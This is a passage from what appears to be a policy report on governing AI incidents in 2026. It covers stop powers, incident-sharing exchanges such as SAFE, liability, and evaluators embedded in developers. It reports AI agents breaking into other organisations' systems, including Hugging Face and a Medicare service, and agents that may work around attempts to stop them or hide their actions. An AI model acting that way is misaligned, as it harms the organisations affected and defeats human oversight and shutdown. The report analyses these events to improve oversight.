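| Commerce Department | Controls exports; its centre, CAISSI, tests models that developers submit voluntarily | Through an export order, as in June |
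| Federal Trade Commission | Enforces the law against unfair or deceptive practices | By asking a court for an order |
| Pentagon | Buys models; Michael is building the reporting system | On its own networks and in contractors' defence work |
| Director of national intelligence | Chairs the task force and coordinates policy | None of his own over a private company |
| Treasury, NSA and CISA | Share responsibility for the voluntary testing framework | None under that framework |
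| California and New York | Receive incident reports and can seek fines | None under SB 53 or the RAISE Act |

The voluntary testing framework comes from Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*. The order assigned the work to the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA). It gave the Commerce Department, whose centre had been testing models for years, only a consulting role. In August officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish the framework, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries that other developers would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon also run Gold Eagle, a clearing house for software flaws that AI models discover, as Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes.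 If a model finds a flaw and exploits it without permission, its developer might have to deal with almost every body in the table. The task force has asked for clearer reporting requirements with less duplication.

The Commerce Department has also lost some of its control over CAISSI. In June White House officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the new order took effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. About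 six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre, according to a senior official in his department.

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* does not name them. Critics fear that political appointees could change or tone down findings to please the industry. Defenders say the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre needs both, as it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months.

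Both sides may be right. A centre that reports to the White House is more likely to get its findings to officials there before they act, which may not have happened with Fable 5. But informal reporting leaves no clear record of who asked for a finding to be changed. Publishing the results would be a good protection against interference, because outside researchers could compare them with their own. An informal reporting line combined with a halt to publication is therefore more worrying than either alone.

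### Who may order an AI system to stop

No authority in the table has a general power to halt a dangerous model. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, reaches the same conclusion about American law as a whole. Congress has created no such power, and state laws require reports and disclosures but do not let officials interrupt a system. Trump's June order does not name anyone who may stop a deployment.

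Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, argues that the phrase "kill switch" makes the problem sound like one of engineering. A law about stopping a system has to settle what can technically be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. His first example is an escalator, where all four matters are simple. Even so, in February 2026, riders at a Massachusetts station passed a trapped man for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. With AI agents, almost all four matters are in dispute. Several companies control different parts of the system, stopping it in one place may leave copies running elsewhere, and the agents may work around attempts to stop them.

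To find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, Perez had two language models from different developers classify about 1,400 incidents under rules he had fixed beforehand. Nobody stopped the system in about 970 of the 1,213 incidents he kept, or roughly 80%. That share may exaggerate the problem, because the data include only incidents that involved harm and so omit cases where an operator switched a system off in time. Where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the missing element for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional, such as authority. For physical harms and for agents, it was mostly technical capacity.

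A law that only names an official who can order a shutdown would therefore help least with agents, which have caused the most alarm. OpenAI had full authority over its own research models in July 2026 and still needed nine days to find and switch off every version. Perez would require companies to maintain a working way to stop an agent at each point where someone could halt it. He would also let authorities order infrastructure operators, presumably including hosts, to carry out an emergency stop, and would give regulators and independent evaluators enforceable access to the evidence. He surveyed 40 laws and other instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. None of the 40 fully covered how the parties should coordinate, what evidence they must keep, or when the system may restart.

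The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act are both before Congress. Members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face attack. Neither bill had created a federal power to stop an AI system by 4 October, when Perez wrote that none existed. In September, senators were also considering a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand evidence that AI companies take reasonable care to prevent harm. Another bill would require developers to report a model's attempts to evade human oversight. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

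California may act sooner. In November Newsom proposed letting state officials intervene in a developer's work if they judge its models to be at risk of "going rogue", according to a Politico report summarised in ASPI's *US officials find no cyberattack behind a week of outages* (2026). He also wants independent safety monitors inside the companies and "emergency brakes" to shut down dangerous models. The monitors would meet one of Perez's demands, because officials would no longer depend on the developer for evidence.

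The proposal is a plan for legislation, and its effect would depend largely on the details lawmakers add. They should avoid the flaws of the June export order, for which Lutnick published no evidence, set no end date and offered no appeal. A state statute could let officials stop a model for a few days on reasonable suspicion, then require them to justify any longer stop to a judge. It would also have to deal with copies in other states. California could order a developer based there to switch off the models it runs itself, but if a host in Virginia holds a copy, the developer might only be able to ask the host to switch it off.

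## Industry exchanges for AI incidents and the incentive to stay silent

Part of the AI industry proposed its own reporting scheme while most governments were still deciding what to require. On 4 August 2026, three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a coalition called the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members would report break-ins and near misses to SAFE in confidence, and SAFE would look for failures common to several companies and recommend ways to prevent them. Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face worked on the first version, according to *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software.

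### What members would report, and when

According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would have to report three kinds of event:

- an AI system enters or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation;
- it breaches confidential information;
- it keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

They would also report certain near misses and preserve the evidence, including prompts, records of the agent's actions, and the permissions and credentials it held. An event would count even if nobody was hurt, so SAFE would cover the attack on Hugging Face. California officials said that attack did not meet their state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A developer would still have to report if it believed its agent was in a simulation, as Anthropic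 did.

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Tell affected organisations | As soon as possible; within 72 hours for customers whose data may credibly have leaked |
| Send SAFE a confidential report | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on repairs | 90 days |

Cybersecurity Dive reported the 72-hour limit and said that security, legal and investigative constraints could delay the public report. A cautious lawyer could use that exception in almost any case.

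If OpenAI had been a member when it recorded the Medicare breach on 12 August, and the deadline had been counted from that date, its confidential report would have been due on 18 August. Australia should have been told by about then. OpenAI actually wrote to Australia on 10 September, one day before the public report would have been due.

An exchange could also connect cases that look separate to each company. If Irregular, the contractor behind the faulty test environments, had belonged to a working exchange, its report would have been due by 31 July, four business days after Anthropic's warning. SAFE could then have asked other members whether they used the same environments.

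SAFE's members would still need to agree on what to count as an incident. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) reviewed the definitions used in laws and public databases and found that only some include harm that nearly happened. They also ask whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. That question applies to Irregular's environments, because one fault let several developers' models into real companies' systems. Counting it once would help engineers find the cause, but each affected company would still need its own warning.

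Reports of near misses may be the most useful. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news, although others running similar agents need to know about it. He added that the usual way of announcing software flaws doesn't suit agents, because there may be no patch to issue when a model uses access it shouldn't have had.

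### Who would run SAFE, and who has joined

Under the draft, no single company or part of the industry would control SAFE's findings, and government agencies could attend only as "non-controlling observers". This should reassure companies that fear regulators, but it also means nobody present could compel a member to answer. The Linux Foundation says the scheme focuses on shared learning "rather than on blame or enforcement", and no public account mentions a penalty for missing a deadline.

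Nvidia's position makes neutrality harder. It helped launch the alliance, and in September it agreed to buy Hugging Face, so two of the five named contributors to the draft will have the same owner. It also sells a monitoring system, Sentry, that can stop misbehaving agents but runs only on Nvidia hardware, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI nu a intrat în consorțiul Nvidia cu peste 100 de companii*. Nvidia would profit if SAFE recommended that kind of monitoring. The alliance's move to the Linux Foundation, announced on 14 September (Linux Foundation, 2026), reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

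By early October the alliance had more than 100 members, including Microsoft. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* named Amazon as a new member in August. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had not joined, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). Those are the four developers whose agents broke into other organisations during the tests of 2026. When asked about OpenAI's absence, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, said several big companies had not signed and hundreds of others were waiting for approval.

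The developers absent from SAFE are backing other groups. OpenAI runs a cybersecurity information exchange called Defense Factory, which Anthropic, Google and Amazon's cloud business support. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want to set up a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The evidence could end up split among several exchanges, which is the problem SAFE was meant to solve.

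As far as is publicly known, SAFE is still a proposal. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists it as a request for comments, so joining the alliance doesn't yet commit anyone to report anything.

### Two older exchanges

The largest developers already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined, its executive director told a congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement for voluntarily sharing three kinds of information, which the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists as weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks; threats from people trying to attack or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm.

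MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, launched its AI Incident Sharing initiative in 2024 with more than 15 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Intel and JPMorgan Chase. Anyone can submit an incident, and MITRE considers organisations that do so for membership. Members receive anonymised data on attacks and accidents involving AI systems, according to Dark Reading's *MITRE Launches AI Incident Sharing Initiative*. The listed collaborators do not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

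| | SAFE | Frontier Model Forum | MITRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | Draft of August 2026 | Agreement of March 2025 | 2024 |
| Participants | None committed yet; the alliance has over 100 members | Six large developers | More than 15 companies at launch |
| Subject | What agents did or nearly did to others | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Attacks on AI systems and accidents involving them |
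| Recipients | SAFE, affected parties and later the public | Other members | Approved contributors |
| Public evidence of use | None | The Forum's own statement; OpenAI's confirmation of one project | None since the launch |

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged information, including vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks. Outsiders can't check how much they shared or how quickly. There is stronger evidence that members share information about unauthorised distillation, which is used to copy models. OpenAI confirmed in 2026 that it was doing so through the Forum, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

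Developers can easily cooperate on distillation because each is a victim, and a warning from one helps them all protect their revenue. When a developer reports that its own agent broke into a hospital, it bears the embarrassment and legal risk, while the hospital and the developer's competitors get most of the benefit. The Forum's success with distillation is therefore weak evidence that its members would report their own agents' break-ins.

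### Antitrust and liability

Competitors who exchange information must also consider antitrust law, which forbids agreements that restrain competition. Sharing a description of a new jailbreak carries little risk, but sharing a full incident report carries more because it may reveal what an unreleased model can do or when it will go on sale. If three developers read the report and all postpone their next models, a regulator might ask whether they had agreed to do so.

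OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were unsure how much they could legally share even about distillation, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat*. The Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working with members' experts and lawyers on the scope of its agreement, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill that would reduce this uncertainty for legitimate work on AI security. Companies have an interest in exaggerating the obstacle, since antitrust law is a respectable reason for not sharing what they would prefer to keep quiet. Antitrust law gives them no reason to withhold a warning from an organisation whose systems their agent entered, since that organisation is rarely a competitor.

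Liability deters reporting more directly. SAFE has no safe harbour, a rule that would protect companies from legal consequences when they report. According to TinyFish's commentary on the proposal, *flight recorders without immunity*, the draft leaves regulators and affected parties with all their legal rights. In a lawsuit, a victim's lawyers can therefore demand the evidence that a member keeps for SAFE.

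SAFE's supporters compare it with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the software around an agent could serve as its "flight recorder". But flight recorders help official investigators after an accident, while NASA's system collects voluntary reports, mostly of mistakes that did not cause one. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator normally doesn't penalise pilots for unintentional violations they have reported. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, so even aviation's rules would not have given OpenAI immunity for the break-in at Hugging Face. The protection is a better model for near misses, because they harm no one.

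The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields American companies from liability and antitrust claims when they share indicators of cyber threats with each other or the federal government under its rules. Congress let the Act lapse on 30 September 2025, then extended it only until September 2026, according to the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*. Another short extension moved the expiry to December. A company can hardly plan a reporting programme when these protections may expire every few months.

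Even if Congress renews the Act, it will cover only part of what SAFE needs. The method an agent used to get into a server could count as a threat indicator, but an explanation of how training led the agent to break in might not. The Act also protects only the sharing of information, so Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI over the attack itself. Frontier Model Forum (2026) has called for clearer protections for companies that share information responsibly, and GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. The White House task force's November recommendation would move toward such protections only if its relief extends to developers.

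### When silence gives a company away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that companies should disclose bad news even when no law requires it. Suppose three developers have counted their agents' break-ins over the past year and found none, five and 20. Each can prove its number at no cost, and customers know that all three have counted.

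Suppose three developers have had zero, five and 20 break-ins, and customers know these figures but not which developer has which. The developer with none publishes its figure to win business. Customers then expect 12.5 from each of the other two, the average of five and 20, so the developer with five does better by publishing. Customers can then tell that the last developer has 20, and it gains nothing by staying silent. With more developers, the same process continues from the best record to the worst.

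The argument fails if customers don't know whether a developer has anything to disclose, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose 100 developers used a faulty test environment, and one in five had a break-in. Half of the 100 have searched their logs. Of these 50, 40 found nothing and publish proof of it, and 10 found a break-in and stay silent. The other 50 are silent because they haven't searched, although 10 of them also had a break-in. Customers therefore know that 20 of the 60 silent developers had a break-in, a chance of one in three. A developer that found a break-in stays silent because customers can't distinguish it from those that never searched, whereas admitting the break-in would raise their estimate from one in three to certainty.

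The events of 2026 made it believable that a developer could be unaware of its own incidents. OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's first search of its records missed an incident. A developer that says nothing may therefore be concealing a break-in, or its monitoring may be poor. Developers also have an incentive to monitor poorly, because one that never searches its logs has nothing to admit. An exchange could make ignorance a weaker excuse by requiring each member to declare every quarter which records it searched and what it found.

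### A worked example

Suppose a developer finds that its agent copied files from a company that hasn't noticed. Reporting the incident would cost the developer $10 million in lawyers, compensation and lost customers. If it conceals the incident and someone finds out, it will lose $40 million. The developer estimates a 20% chance of that, so concealment costs 0.2 × $40 million = $8 million on average. This is less than the cost of reporting, so the developer conceals the incident.

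A regulator could get the developer to report in two ways. It could promise smaller penalties, which might cut the cost of reporting to 6, below the average cost of 8 for concealment. Or it could improve detection, which might raise the chance of discovery to 0.3 and the average cost of concealment to 12, above the original cost of reporting. With the original costs, the developer reports once the chance of discovery passes 0.25.

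The example leaves out the company whose files the agent copied. If an early warning would save that company 30, concealment leaves the two companies worse off in total, even though it is cheaper for the developer. The example also leaves out how relief affects prevention. A developer that expects lighter penalties may spend less on a secure sandbox. Granting relief only for incidents reported promptly, and never reducing what victims can claim, would limit this danger.

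It also treats the developer as one person facing one incident. An engineer who fears for her job may hide a fault that her employer would want to report. If a developer conceals five similar incidents, the chance that someone discovers at least one is about 67%, assuming each discovery is independent, and one discovery could expose the rest. The developer can also delay its report, which is often more tempting than permanent silence because the developer can tell itself that it is still investigating.

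OpenAI's conduct in Australia shows another limit of the example. Anyone else seems to have had almost no chance of discovering the Medicare breach. By the example's logic, OpenAI should have stayed silent, but it reported the breach, though late. It may have valued its reputation with governments, expected its wider review to become public, or thought that Australia ought to know.

### Evaluators inside the companies

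In September 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could make discovery more likely without any new law. In the worked example, outsiders already discover one concealed incident in five. If an embedded evaluator independently found more than one in 16 of the incidents that outsiders miss, the chance of discovery would rise above 0.25, and the developer would do better to report. Evaluators who regularly searched the logs would also make it harder for the developer to claim that it had not looked.

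These gains depend on what the evaluators can see. The terms of the September pledges do not seem to be public, so the closest comparison is METR's August investigation at OpenAI. METR could only ask for evidence, and OpenAI chose the date range. An embedded evaluator with those limits could miss most of what a developer wanted to hide. The wider date range in Anthropic's later agreement with METR would make it easier to find early warnings.

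Evaluators would need to run their own searches across all of a developer's records, since Anthropic alone had to scan about 481 million transcripts. Automated searches won't be enough, so evaluators would also need to speak privately to staff. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Many of those were presumably ordinary service failures, and an agent that hides its actions should be harder for software to notice than those.

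It matters just as much who the evaluators are allowed to tell. The loss of 40 in the example comes from customers, courts and regulators, so a discovery does the developer little harm if the evaluator can report only to the developer's managers. METR could publish its findings, but OpenAI could remove non-public information first. An evaluator who reports to a committee of the board can bypass a manager who wants to hide a problem, though the directors may share the manager's reasons for silence.

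A better contract would let the evaluator warn an affected party directly if the developer had not done so within a fixed time, perhaps the 72 hours in SAFE's draft. The developer could keep its training methods confidential, because the affected party needs to know only which system the agent entered, when and how. The contract should also stop the developer from dismissing the evaluator for giving the warning. Otherwise the evaluator might wait for the developer to speak first, as Irregular waited for its customers. GovAI would go further and require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, so that the developer could not decide whether to have one.

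An evaluator at Anthropic would still see little of how customers use Claude on Bedrock or on the Pentagon's networks. Finding an incident there would require an evaluator at the cloud host or the Pentagon, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can promise on its own.
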